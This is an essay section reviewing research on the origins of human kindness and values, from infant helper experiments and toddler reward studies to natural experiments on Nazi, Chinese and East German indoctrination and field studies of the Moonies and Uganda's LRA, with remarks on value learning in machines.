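Developmental psychologists can't raise a child without human company, so they study babies and toddlers, who have had less time to learn from other people. Their experiments test whether babies prefer characters who help others and whether toddlers help strangers.

### What early appearance can show

If a trait appears before a child has had any chance to learn it, she must have been born with it or with something that produces it. For example, a foal stands within an hour or two of birth, so we don't think its mother taught it to. Psychologists have applied similar reasoning to kindness. If babies favour kind characters at six months, before they can talk or anyone has explained sharing to them, upbringing seems an unlikely source of the preference.

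But a six-month-old has already had many chances to learn that people who help her are worth having around. She has spent perhaps 1,500 hours awake, mostly near people who feed her, pick her up and pass her things she can't reach. By 18 months she has spent more than 5,000 hours awake. Babies also learn a good deal about the sounds of the language spoken around them in their first year, so the early appearance of a preference doesn't by itself show that it is innate.

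A trait's early appearance limits how much learning could have contributed to it but doesn't rule learning out. Similarly, late appearance doesn't show that a trait is learned, since beards grow at puberty without any learning.

### The climber on the hill

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, reports the best-known experiment on babies' preferences. Babies watched a climber, a wooden shape with eyes, try and fail to get up a steep hill. Sometimes a helper came up behind and pushed it to the top, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it back down. The babies watched until they began to lose interest, a sign that they had taken the events in. An experimenter then offered them the helper and the hinderer and noted which one they reached for.

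All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper (Medical Xpress, 2007). If the six-month-olds had chosen at random, all 12 would have picked the helper in only about one in 4,000 experiments. A second experiment ruled out a simple preference for the direction the characters moved. In a third, babies preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

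Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom argued that these preferences had an essential ingredient of moral judgment, because the characters had never done anything to the babies. The science journalist Jason Goldman concluded that this kind of evaluation was a building block of moral thinking and "potentially innate". But other people had often helped the babies, who might have learned from this that helpful people are good to be near and then preferred a helpful wooden triangle for the same reason.

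Babies could also like helpers without wanting to help, just as a con man would rather have generous neighbours than mean ones. Even if every baby preferred the helper, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether they cared what happened to the climber.

### A thousand babies

Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice repeated a related experiment in which a puppet tries to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither repetition found a reliable preference. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) showed an animated version of the hill experiment to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, and 16 of them reached for the helper.

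*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports the largest test. It was the fourth project of ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats well-known infant experiments in many laboratories, and Hamlin was a co-author. Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Some babies saw the hill show, while others saw a version in which the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, to check whether any preference depended on there being someone to help.

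In the hill show, 49.34% of the babies chose the helper. In the version with the object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50% or from the other.

With roughly half of the 567 babies in each version, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true share who prefer the helper under these conditions is unlikely to be much above 55%. In 2007, 26 of 28 babies (93%) chose the helper. A sample of 28 can easily exaggerate a real preference, but it is very unlikely to show 93% when the true share is 55%. Either the original result was a rare fluke or something about the procedure differed.

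The new study also has a weakness, because its analysis left out 44% of the babies tested. Babies have short attention spans and can do few things that a researcher can score. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which looks back on ten years of ManyBabies projects, concludes that larger samples alone can't remove such limits. If babies reach for a toy because it is nearer, their choices aren't evidence about their morals, however many babies are tested.

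### Replies about stimuli and age

Defenders of the original finding can argue that small details of the show may matter. In the 2007 version, the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it up, and critics suggested that babies simply like whichever character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this explanation against another, that babies need to see what the climber wants. Her results suggested that the important thing was whether the climber looked toward its goal. If she is right, babies who prefer the helper might not reveal it when the climber's eyes wander. But Hamlin gave Schlingloff and colleagues detailed advice on their procedure and took part in the ManyBabies study, so careless copying of the show is unlikely to explain either result.

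Another possibility is that the hill scene is a poor test. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a successful replication with a different scene, in which one character returns a lost ball and another takes it away. The experimenters measured how long babies looked at each character instead of which one they reached for. Looking time may be a more sensitive measure, because reaching gives only a single either-or result per baby. But people also look longer at things for reasons other than liking them, and the result comes from one laboratory. The study also found mixed evidence on whether the babies could evaluate a character who helped only sometimes.

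The preference may also develop later than Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom thought. The ManyBabies study doesn't rule this out, since its oldest babies were ten and a half months old, but the even split that Schlingloff and colleagues found at around 15 months counts against it. Later development would also weaken the argument that the preference is innate, because babies who start to prefer helpers only at 11 months have had nearly twice as long to learn to do so as the six-month-olds in the original study.

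This matters for the dispute over how crude people's innate rewards are. To prefer the helper, a baby has to work out what the climber is trying to do and then judge another character by its effect on that goal. If babies were born able to do this, Pope's doubts about how much a genome can specify would be hard to maintain. The failed replications take away what had looked like a strong counterexample. Pope could still be wrong, because babies could have innate social rewards much simpler than a liking for helpful strangers, such as the reward for a smile in the earlier example of the girl and her brother.

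### Toddlers who help strangers

The evidence that toddlers help people is much firmer. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children aged 18 months with a man they had just met, who had trouble with ten simple tasks. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or he bumped into the doors of a closed cabinet with his hands full of magazines.

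Each task had a control version in which the experimenter had no problem. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped the cabinet while trying to put the magazines on top of it. Each child saw five tasks with a problem and five without. A child who just likes picking things up should do so equally often in both versions.

In six of the ten tasks, children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed help. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or mentioned his problem. He never thanked or rewarded them.

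Warneken and Tomasello argued that children of 18 months are too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help, and that many of the tasks would have been new to them. In a later paper, *The roots of human altruism* (2008), they called infants "naturally altruistic" and said socialization plays its main role later in childhood, when children deal with more people and take up the norms of their own community.

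Their comparison with chimpanzees avoids some of the problems with arguing from age. Three young chimpanzees in the 2006 study also handed over things that a familiar carer was reaching for, but didn't help with the other kinds of problem. Humans had raised all three and rewarded them for giving up objects they were holding, so training may have played a part. Warneken, Hare and colleagues therefore tested semi-free-ranging chimpanzees in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (2007). These chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human about as much as human infants did, whether or not they were rewarded, and some used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee get food. Chimpanzees don't receive a human moral education, so their helping suggests that an inclination to help can develop without one.

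### Paying toddlers to help

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello studied what happens when an adult rewards a child for helping. The reward was a toy cube that made an appealing jingle when the child dropped it down a tube. In the first phase, an adult repeatedly dropped things out of her reach, and each child had to help five times to go on to the second phase. The adult responded to the help in one of three ways, chosen at random for each child. In the second phase, children received nothing for helping and usually had to leave a musical toy to help.

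| Adult's response to help in the first phase | Share of later trials in which children helped |
|---|---|
| Gave the child a cube | 53% |
| Thanked and praised the child | 81% |
| Took the object without a word | 89% |

The children who had earned cubes helped significantly less than those in either of the other groups. Children who were praised and children who were met with silence didn't differ significantly in how much they helped. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) reports that material rewards had a similar effect on sharing that leaves a child with less for herself.

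Simple reinforcement learning doesn't predict this. Suppose helping is already worth 10 points to a child and a cube is worth another 10, so she comes to expect 20. When the cubes stop, her expectation should fall back towards 10 but not below it, so she should help at least as readily as a child who never saw a cube. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that a child who receives rewards comes to see helping as a way to get them. She may also just be annoyed that the cubes have stopped. Either way, rewarding a child for behaving well can make her less inclined to do it without a reward, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to produce concern for others by rewarding its outward signs.

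Each group had only 12 children, all of whom were already willing to help. Another 18 children never reached the second phase because they wouldn't leave their parent, didn't help or helped too rarely. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might do some good when a child has little inclination to help.

They also take the result as evidence that early helping is intrinsically motivated, meaning that children do it for its own sake. That seems reasonable, but a motivation can be intrinsic without being innate. In 1973 Mark Lepper and colleagues found the same effect in children of three to five who enjoyed drawing. Those who drew for an expected reward later drew less than those who hadn't been promised one. Yet nobody thinks evolution gave people a specific drive to draw. The girl in the earlier example who saves a biscuit for her brother at six also does it for its own sake, after years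 of learning to care about him.

### What happens at home

In *The Developing Social Context of Infant Helping in Two U.S. Samples*, the psychologist Audun Dahl (2015) tested the assumption that parents haven't yet had much influence on toddlers' helping. Dahl collected descriptions of helping from 76 mothers and filmed everyday life in 51 families, with children between 11 and 25 months old. Most children helped at home from around their first birthday, and their families frequently encouraged, thanked or praised them for it. By 18 months, then, a child in one of these middle-class American homes could have had half a year of helping and being praised for it.

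*Happily Unhelpful* found that parents ranked praise among the main reasons their children help, even at the youngest ages. One mother said her 23-month-old son's help was usually no help at all, but that she praised him for it while correcting him.

*Better Language — Faster Helper* summarizes work by Dahl in which one-year-olds whose parents encouraged them more were more inclined to help later. This correlation doesn't by itself show that praise causes helping, because children who are keen to help give their parents more to praise, and helpful parents may pass on genes as well as encouragement. The same summary includes more convincing evidence from the laboratory, where infants also helped more when an experimenter encouraged and praised them.

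By age two, encouragement seems to matter less. Warneken and Tomasello (2013) found that neither a parent's presence nor encouragement changed how much 24-month-olds helped. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that other toddlers of about that age helped even when the adult was facing away and didn't know she needed help. Encouragement may be important while children are still learning what helping involves, but make little difference once they help readily. The 2013 experiment can't rule this out, because its participants had already had about a year of practice at helping.

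The two sides are closer than they first appear. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, Dahl wanted to test three accounts of early helping. It may be a natural tendency, it may come from socialization, or it may develop through guided participation, in which caregivers build on babies' interest in what adults are doing. *How, not whether* (2018) recommends giving up the choice between biology and socialization and asking instead how other people contribute. That is a sensible research programme, but someone who wants to reproduce the process still has to know which parts of it come from the baby.

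### Helping without much concern

It is also unclear how much early helping comes from concern for others. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* found that children of about 18 months helped no more when the other person needed it more, while preschoolers favoured people in greater need. At 14 months, infants hand over whatever the adult is reaching for now and ignore what he was reaching for earlier. Most of these experiments also begin with a warm-up that gets the child used to passing things to the experimenter, and infants help far less without it. A toddler who picks up a marker for an adult may want him to have it, or may just enjoy the game of giving things to people.

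Even a child who helps because it is fun learns what other people want and how they react when they get it. According to shard theory, concern for them could grow from this experience. Early helping is common enough for most children to have it. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* reports, based on laboratory and ethnographic research, that young children around the world are eager to join in with adults' chores.

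Dahl's account also requires something innate. Parents can encourage a one-year-old by smiling and thanking her only if she already likes smiles and thanks. She might have learned to like them because they tend to come with food and cuddles, or she might have been born liking them, as Byrnes would expect. The helping experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, because the people who smiled at each child also fed and cuddled her.

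## Natural experiments on indoctrination at school

Twin studies compare families within one culture, but governments sometimes change what a whole generation learns. Slightly older children, or children across a border, learn something else. Economists treat these changes as *natural experiments*, events that divide people into groups for reasons that have little to do with the people themselves. They have studied Germans who grew up under Nazism, Chinese students who got new politics textbooks, and Germans who lived on either side of the Berlin Wall.

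### Comparing people by birth year and place

Germans born in 1930 went to Nazi schools and those born in 1950 didn't, and neither group chose when or where to be born. The effect of indoctrination is harder to measure in adults who join a violent movement, because they may have agreed with it beforehand.

But people born in different years differ in much more than their schooling. Germans born in 1930 also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger. Yuchtman (2023), an economist who worked on the Chinese study, warns that cohorts taught different curricula have usually grown up in different environments too.

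One solution is to find a reform that reached different places in different years. Suppose province A introduces new textbooks in 2008 and province B keeps the old ones. Researchers later ask students how much they trust the government, on a scale from 1 to 5. In A, the average is 3.0 for students who started high school in 2007 and 3.3 for those who started in 2008. In B, it is 3.1 and 3.2. Trust would probably have risen by 0.1 in A anyway, as it did in B, so the textbooks get credit for only the other 0.2. This method is called difference in differences. With many provinces, researchers fit an equation like this:

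attitude = cohort effect + province effect + β × new curriculum + individual variation

"New curriculum" is 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the others, so β is the effect of the books. Lasting differences between provinces and changes that affect a whole cohort nationwide cancel out. A local event could still bias the estimate, but only if it affected one year's entrants and had little effect on those a year older.

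### Germans who grew up under Nazism

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to study 5,300 people whose parents and grandparents were all German, across 264 towns and cities. Respondents answered, on a seven-point scale, seven questions about Jews, such as whether Jews should have equal rights and how the respondent would feel about a Jewish neighbour.

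Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. About 4% of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites. The difference fell to 3.9 points when the comparison included only people born before 1950, which is probably fairer because antisemitism is generally less common among Germans born later.

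People born in the 1920s also went through Nazi schools or youth organisations. On average, they too were more hostile to Jews, but only the women had an unusually high share of committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. As evidence, they found that fewer men of this generation survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

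Growing up under Nazism also had a larger effect in places where openly antisemitic parties had done well before the Nazis. These parties had competed in German elections since the 1890s and won more than 40% of the vote in some districts. According to the fitted model, people born in the 1930s were 4.3 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites in a town where the parties had won no votes, and about 12 points more likely where they had won 20%. The surveys recorded where people lived when interviewed, not where they had gone to school. If people had moved in between, that would tend to make the measured pattern weaker than the real one.

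Voth concluded that indoctrination has to be compatible with something people already believe, as Sokol (2015) reported in the *Jerusalem Post*. The 4.3-point figure suggests this is slightly too strong, although some places had no antisemitic votes only because no antisemitic candidate stood there.

It's less clear how much of the effect came from school. Radio ownership, cinema seats and Nazi party membership varied between towns, and none of them predicted the extra antisemitism of this generation. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and the Hitler Youth caused most of it. But those were much the same everywhere, so the study can't measure their effect by comparing towns. Children born in 1939 were also only about six when the war ended, and few can have spent long in a Nazi classroom. Voigtländer and Voth reply that children of that age can already be prejudiced against outsiders.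 That's true, but they may have learned the prejudice from their parents. Comparing people born in 1930 with those born in 1938 would test the effect of schooling better, because the older ones had years more of Nazi schooling.

Some people probably also hid their antisemitism, which has been disreputable in Germany since 1945. If older people were just more candid, we would expect more committed antisemites among people born in the 1920s than among those born in the 1930s, but there were fewer. The deaths of so many fanatical young men weaken that argument, though, because they may have reduced the number in the older group.

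### A new politics textbook in China

In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied a reform that came much closer to a controlled experiment. Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new high school textbooks at different times, and only for entering students. Outside Shanghai, almost every province changed from the same old politics books to the same new ones. Students had good reason to learn the material, since politics was part of the college entrance process.

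The government had said openly that it wanted to shape students' views. The new books explained that a legitimate government is under the rule of law and praised "orderly" political participation under the Communist Party. They also warned that markets left to themselves cause waste and inequality. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones.

In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. About 94% picked out the cover of the textbook they should have used, given their province and starting year, so the reform evidently happened on schedule.

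| Topic | What the government wanted | Effect of the new books |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | More trust, and less belief that bribery is common | Moved as intended |
| Democracy | Seeing China as democratic, with caution about unrestrained democracy | Moved as intended |
| Markets | More scepticism about free markets | Moved as intended |
| National and ethnic identity | A Chinese identity shared by all ethnic groups | Slight, not significant |
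| Environment | More willingness to protect it | Slightly the wrong way, not significant |

The attitudes that changed shifted by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. Students who had used the new books were also less likely to own stocks or bonds. They were no more likely to have worked with students from ethnic minorities, and they didn't trust banks, foreign investors or people in general any more than other students did. So the books had made students think better of officials without making them more trusting overall.

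Cantoni and colleagues also estimated how many students the books had persuaded. Suppose 40% of students would trust local officials after reading the old books, and 45% would after reading the new ones. The new books have then persuaded 5 of every 60 students who wouldn't otherwise have trusted officials, a *persuasion rate* of about 8%. The median rate across all the questions was also about 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. Cantoni and colleagues call these effects substantial, and they are large compared with estimates for television and radio. But on a typical question, more than nine in ten of the students whom the new books could have persuaded didn't change their minds.

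Chinese students might have been afraid to answer honestly, or given the answers that would earn marks in an exam, so the researchers checked for both. Students answered privately online, and the survey avoided taboo subjects such as multi-party elections. Many gave unflattering answers, with 65% rating their trust in local government at 3 or less out of 5. Cautious students, who had more reason to hide their opinions, showed no larger effect than bolder ones. These checks make deliberate flattery unlikely. They can't rule out that some students learned from the books which opinions are respectable, but Cantoni and colleagues point out that a government would value that result too.

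Another weakness is the sample, since only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates responded. The researchers later gave a paper version to 347 students who hadn't taken part. The results were in the same direction for eight of the twelve groups of questions, including those on trust, bribery and markets, but were quite different for confidence in ordinary people's political judgment. Peking University students are also better than most at learning from textbooks, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could make it smaller.

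### East and West Germans after reunification

From 1949 until 1990, East Germans lived under communism while West Germans lived in a market economy. The wartime Allies had drawn the border for reasons unrelated to Germans' views on the welfare state. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used this division in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (2007) to test whether a political system changes what people want from the state.

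"Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)" uses a large German household survey, which in 1997 and 2002 included questions about who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. East Germans were more in favour of state support than West Germans, even after adjusting for income and other circumstances, although four decades of intrusive government might have turned them against the state. In the 1997 data they were roughly 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say that the state should be mainly or solely responsible. The gap was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

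The gap narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to close. In the working version of their paper (2006), they estimated 20 to 40 years if the pace stayed constant. They attributed about two-thirds of the expected change to people changing their minds and the rest to younger Germans replacing older ones.

Convergence slowed after 2002. When the survey repeated the same questions in 2017, East Germans still wanted more from the state than West Germans did. The views of people who had answered all three times had barely converged since 2002, and most of the remaining change came from younger people replacing older ones. At that pace, views on support for the sick wouldn't converge until about 2115.

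The slowdown also makes an older objection to the study harder to answer. About three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and if those who disliked state control were the most likely to leave, the people who stayed would have been more in favour of the state to begin with. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln replied that a gap caused only by migration wouldn't shrink as individuals got used to the new system. This is a good reply for the years up to 2002, but migration may still have caused part of the gap that remains.

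Like the Nazi study, this one can't isolate the effect of schooling. East Germans also watched state television and relied on the state for jobs and housing. Being used to state support may have mattered as much as what they were taught at school.

### How long taught beliefs last

The beliefs that the Nazis taught were still measurable more than fifty years after the regime fell, and the preferences associated with East German communism were still measurable after 27 years. The Chinese study covers a much shorter period, but the effect was about as strong in its oldest students, who had left high school four years earlier, as in its youngest.

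Beliefs can also persist in later generations. In German towns where the 1930s generation had unusually many committed antisemites, antisemitism was higher among people born after the war, including those born after 1975. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found evidence in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* that parents pass some of these attitudes on to their children. In the 2017 survey, people born in the 1990s to East German parents were more likely than others to want the state to support families, although they had never lived under communism. It made no clear difference whether they were born in the east or the west.

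It is harder to say how many people resisted. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that children born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to oppose it. But about 90% of Germans born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when interviewed. A survey fifty years later can't show how many of them never believed what they were taught and how many believed it at 12 but gave it up by 30. It also can't show how many people held milder prejudices because of Nazism, since the 90% includes everyone who fell just short of a strict definition.

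Indoctrination can also fail altogether. Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence that policies meant to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century had the opposite effect.

### Two ways to read successful indoctrination

One response to the Nazi case is that human values are unreliable. Children with ordinary innate drives grew up to hate people most of them had hardly met, so those drives don't protect a child from learning hatred. The other response is that the learning process worked well, because children learn whatever adults teach them, and in this case adults taught them something terrible. On this view, Pope and Belrose's remark that most people take on their culture's values pretty well also applies to Nazi Germany.

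Children don't absorb everything a government teaches them, so the second reading needs qualifying. Chinese students accepted the lessons about officials and markets but not the one about the environment, which got less space in the textbooks and may have seemed to conflict with economic growth. Nazi teaching worked best where antisemitism was already common. One explanation is that people accept what fits their existing beliefs. Another is that children also learn from their parents and neighbours, and learn a lesson better when those people agree with the teacher. If so, some of the children who resisted Nazism were learning from their parents or neighbours instead. Testing this would require a record of what each child's parents believed at the time.

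Their schooling also didn't necessarily change how much these children cared about others. The three questions used to identify committed antisemites are mostly about what Jews supposedly do, and the Chinese students mainly changed their minds about how officials behave and how well markets work. But denying Jews equal rights is closer to excluding them from moral concern, and the broader measure that includes it was also 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale among Germans born in the 1930s.

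None of the three studies measured everyday kindness, such as whether people raised under Nazism looked after a sick neighbour or shared their food. The nearest evidence comes from economic games. The 2006 working paper cites an experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann in which East Germans showed less solidarity than West Germans towards anonymous partners, and later experiments with students found that the difference persisted. So East Germans wanted the state to look after people but were less generous to strangers themselves, which is a reason not to infer kindness from political opinions.

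Successful indoctrination is therefore weak evidence about how often people come to care about others. It is better evidence that teaching influences whom they regard as dangerous or undeserving, and that this influence may persist through decades of living under another system. Anyone who wanted to reproduce human upbringing in a machine would have to choose what to teach it as carefully as what to reward.

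## Field studies of cults, armed groups and radicalization

Unlike schools, which children can't easily leave, cults have to win over adults who can walk out, and armed groups that kidnap their recruits have to stop them from running away. Interviews with devoted members make both kinds of group look extremely powerful, because they leave out the people who went home. If 50 people go to a meeting and two of them join, studying only those two won't show why the other 48 lost interest. To judge how well a group can change people's values, researchers need to know how many people it tried to change.

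### How many people the Moonies kept

In the 1970s many parents feared losing their children to the Unification Church, whose members the public called Moonies after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. The sociologist Eileen Barker wrote the best-known study of how the church recruited people. Barker (2011) recalls that a member asked whether she would be interested in doing a study if the church gave her access. He was worried because another sociologist was about to give a conference paper on the church based only on press reports and one disaffected former member's account. Barker was able to start about two years later.

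Barker surveyed people at several stages of recruitment. According to BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, her samples from 1978 and 1979 covered 224 British members, 217 people who had attended the church's workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

The workshops lasted two days. The Spectator (1984), reviewing Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, described the methods as the ones every salesman uses, applied on a larger scale. The hosts never left a guest alone and showered everyone with compliments. In Liverpool somebody told Barker she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

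The compliments usually didn't persuade people to join. Of every 1,000 people who attended a workshop, about 100 joined for more than a week, and about 40 were full-time members two years later. (Some summaries of the book give 80 instead of 100.) So at least half of those who joined had left within two years. The guests had volunteered to give up a weekend, so the church must have kept an even smaller share of everyone its members approached.

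The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found similar attrition in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), which followed people through a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and only 9% eventually joined. Galanter gave participants psychological tests along the way and compared those who joined with those who stayed past the first weekend but left later. The two groups believed the church's teachings equally and felt equally close to its members, but those who joined had weaker ties to people outside, so they may have had less reason to go home.

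Attrition can also make a group look better at changing minds than it is. Suppose five guests score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for belief in the doctrine, an average of 6. If the two least convinced leave after the weekend, the average rises to 8 without anyone changing their mind.

### Thought reform and its critics

Many parents thought the church had brainwashed their children. They took the idea from research on communist China and the Korean War, especially the psychiatrist Robert Lifton's 1961 book on *thought reform*. Lifton interviewed Chinese and Western people whom the Chinese authorities had tried to reform, some of them in prison. He described places where the authorities controlled what people heard, made them confess repeatedly, taught them to think in slogans and claimed the right to decide whose lives counted. Later defenders of this account, who often call the process coercive persuasion,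 argue that a cult can achieve much the same thing without locking anyone up.

Barker disagreed. If a weekend of these methods could override people's judgement, most of the guests would have stayed, but the workshop persuaded almost none of them. She therefore thought much of the explanation had to lie in what the recruits were like beforehand and what they were looking for.

Her figures show that the workshops were not irresistible, but they don't show that the people who joined did so freely. A fraudulent investment scheme that takes in only 4% of those who hear about it is still a fraud, and its victims may be the people who were least able to see through it. Some critics of cults think 4% is remarkably high. They point out that only about 1% of the audience answered the call at Billy Graham's Christian rallies, and those people then went back to their jobs and families, while the Moonies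 became full-time missionaries. This is a reasonable point, though someone who gives up a weekend for a workshop is probably more interested to begin with than someone who spends an evening in a stadium. The church's camp at Boonville in California had a reputation for being unusually effective, so the British figures may understate how well the church could recruit elsewhere.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower claim, that brainwashing serves mainly to keep existing members by making it emotionally hard to leave. A low rate of recruitment is therefore no evidence against his claim. The departures within two years are some evidence against it, but a person who leaves after a month may never have reached the stage Zablocki had in mind. A better test would follow people who had already been members for two years and count how many left in the next two.

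None of this research can separate the church's effects on people from what they were like when they arrived. That would require choosing recruits without regard to their personalities or wishes.

### Why abduction in Uganda resembled random selection

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group in northern Uganda, came close to doing this. Joseph Kony, a spirit medium, started it in the late 1980s with the remnants of other rebel forces. It had little support, and lost that in 1991 when it killed and mutilated civilians on a large scale. From then on it kidnapped nearly all its recruits. It took an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people, most of them after 1996.

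In 2005 and 2006 the economist Christopher Blattman and the psychologist Jeannie Annan surveyed 741 young men and boys from the region, 462 of whom the LRA had abducted. Their paper, *The Consequences of Child Soldiering*, explains that families there lived in isolated homesteads among their fields. At night, bands of ten to twenty rebels raided whatever homesteads they came across and took everyone fit to carry loot. They later released young children and older adults but kept nearly all the teenage boys. The officers who had led these raids said they ignored a family's wealth and other characteristics.

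The survey supports the officers' account. Before the war escalated, the abducted youths' families owned about as much land and livestock as other families, their parents had about as much schooling, and the boys were about as likely to be orphans. The two groups differed clearly only in year of birth and in household size, since the rebels seem to have avoided very large households. By contrast, the young men who joined a government militia came from poorer and more agricultural homes, so the survey could detect selection by family background where it existed.

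This makes other boys of the same age from the same place a good comparison group. The war affected them too, so the comparison shows only what abduction added to the effects of growing up in a war zone.

### How the LRA produced loyalty

Beber and Blattman (2013), in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, combined survey data on male and female abductees with interviews of more than 100 former abductees and 25 commanders from the two sides. Only 5% of the male abductees said they had ever received a material reward from the group that abducted them, usually extra food.

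The LRA relied mainly on fear. Over half of the abductees had suffered severe beatings, compared with 12% of other young people. The rebels punished escape attempts with a beating or death, and often made other abductees carry out the punishment. They forced about a quarter of abductees to harm or kill a civilian and 12% to harm a relative or close friend. This got recruits used to violence and convinced them that their families would never take them back.

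Distance and false information made escape seem even more hopeless. The rebels tied up many new abductees, marched them in misleading directions and took them to bases in Sudan as soon as possible. When the Ugandan government offered an amnesty in 2000, Kony appears to have banned radios and hidden the news even from his officers. Commanders told those who heard about it anyway that it was a trick and that the army would kill them.

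Kony also tried to give his recruits a new identity. Most of those held for two weeks or longer went through a ceremony with prayers and holy oil. One abductee said that after this cleansing he was supposed to have no relatives, so if he met his family and the rebels told him to kill them, he would have to. Recruits also heard that the LRA would soon overthrow the government and give its fighters money and high positions.

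About 31% of all abductees said they had felt allegiance to Kony or the LRA at some point, and 11% said they had at some point wanted to stay. Among those held for more than two months, the figures were 63% and 26%. Selection may again explain part of this difference, because people who felt no allegiance had more reason to escape early. One man who spent two years with the rebels said he behaved like a soldier just to survive, but for a while "forgot the survival and became a part of them".

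Younger recruits were easier to win over. Of those abducted at 11 to 13, 34% felt allegiance at some point, compared with 22% of those abducted at 24 to 26. The younger group also stayed about a year on average, while the older group stayed four and a half months. Beber and Blattman argue that this is why the LRA wanted adolescents even though adults made better soldiers. Adults tended to run away, and small children, though obedient, were useless in battle. The gap in allegiance is unlikely to have arisen because only the most impressionable children joined, since the raiders took people of different ages from the same homesteads.

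### What the abductees were like afterwards

About 84% of the abducted boys and men eventually escaped. One earlier study found that such returnees were more hostile and less helpful than other young people, and another found post-traumatic stress in 97% of them. But both studies used whichever children were easiest to reach, and these may well have been the ones who had sought help.

Blattman and Annan's survey had different results. In *From Violence to Voting*, Blattman (2009) used the same data to study civic life.

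| Outcome | Youths the LRA didn't abduct | Estimated effect of abduction |
|---|---|---|
| In a physical fight in the past six months | 7% | 2 points lower, not significant |
| Quarrelsome, threatening or abusive | 7% | 3 points higher, but not robust |
| Kinds of help received from family and friends in the past month, out of 14 | 5.5 | 0.2 lower, not significant |
| Score for psychological distress | 3.8 | 0.6 higher |
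| Voted in the 2005 referendum (over-18s) | 40% | 11 points higher |
| Elected to organize community meetings | 3% | 3 points higher |

The increase in hostile behaviour disappeared in almost every other version of the analysis, so boys who had spent months with a brutal armed group were about as likely to get into fights as neighbouring boys who hadn't. Fewer than 2% of returnees reported insults or fear from their families and neighbours.

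People may not admit to being violent. Blattman argues that aggression would still be rare even if two out of three aggressive youths hid it, but the rate would then be about 21% instead of 7%, which isn't very rare. Under-reporting could hide a difference between the groups only if former abductees under-reported more than the others, and they may have had good reason to seem peaceful.

The higher rates of voting and leadership were linked mainly to how many kinds of violence a youth had witnessed. Each additional kind was associated with a 4 percentage point increase in voting. In interviews, some former abductees said that surviving and escaping had given them a sense of control over their lives. But Blattman found no sign that abduction had made people more altruistic in general. Returnees weren't more involved in volunteering or community groups overall, and their scores for helpful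 and cooperative behaviour were, if anything, slightly lower.

Abductees who had been leaders in the LRA were 26 percentage points less likely to vote than other abductees, which fits less well with the picture of recovery. They were no more aggressive, and the LRA presumably promoted particular kinds of people, so this doesn't show that leadership changed them. But the average abductee was a frightened teenager who carried loot for a few months, and the few who rose through the ranks may have changed in ways that don't show up in the average.

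### Radical opinions and violent acts

Most abductees fought or stole for a cause they didn't believe in, while most people with extreme political views never do anything violent for theirs. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko therefore describe radicalization with two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about the cause at its base, then people who sympathize with it, people who think violence on its behalf is justified, and, at the top, people who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists.

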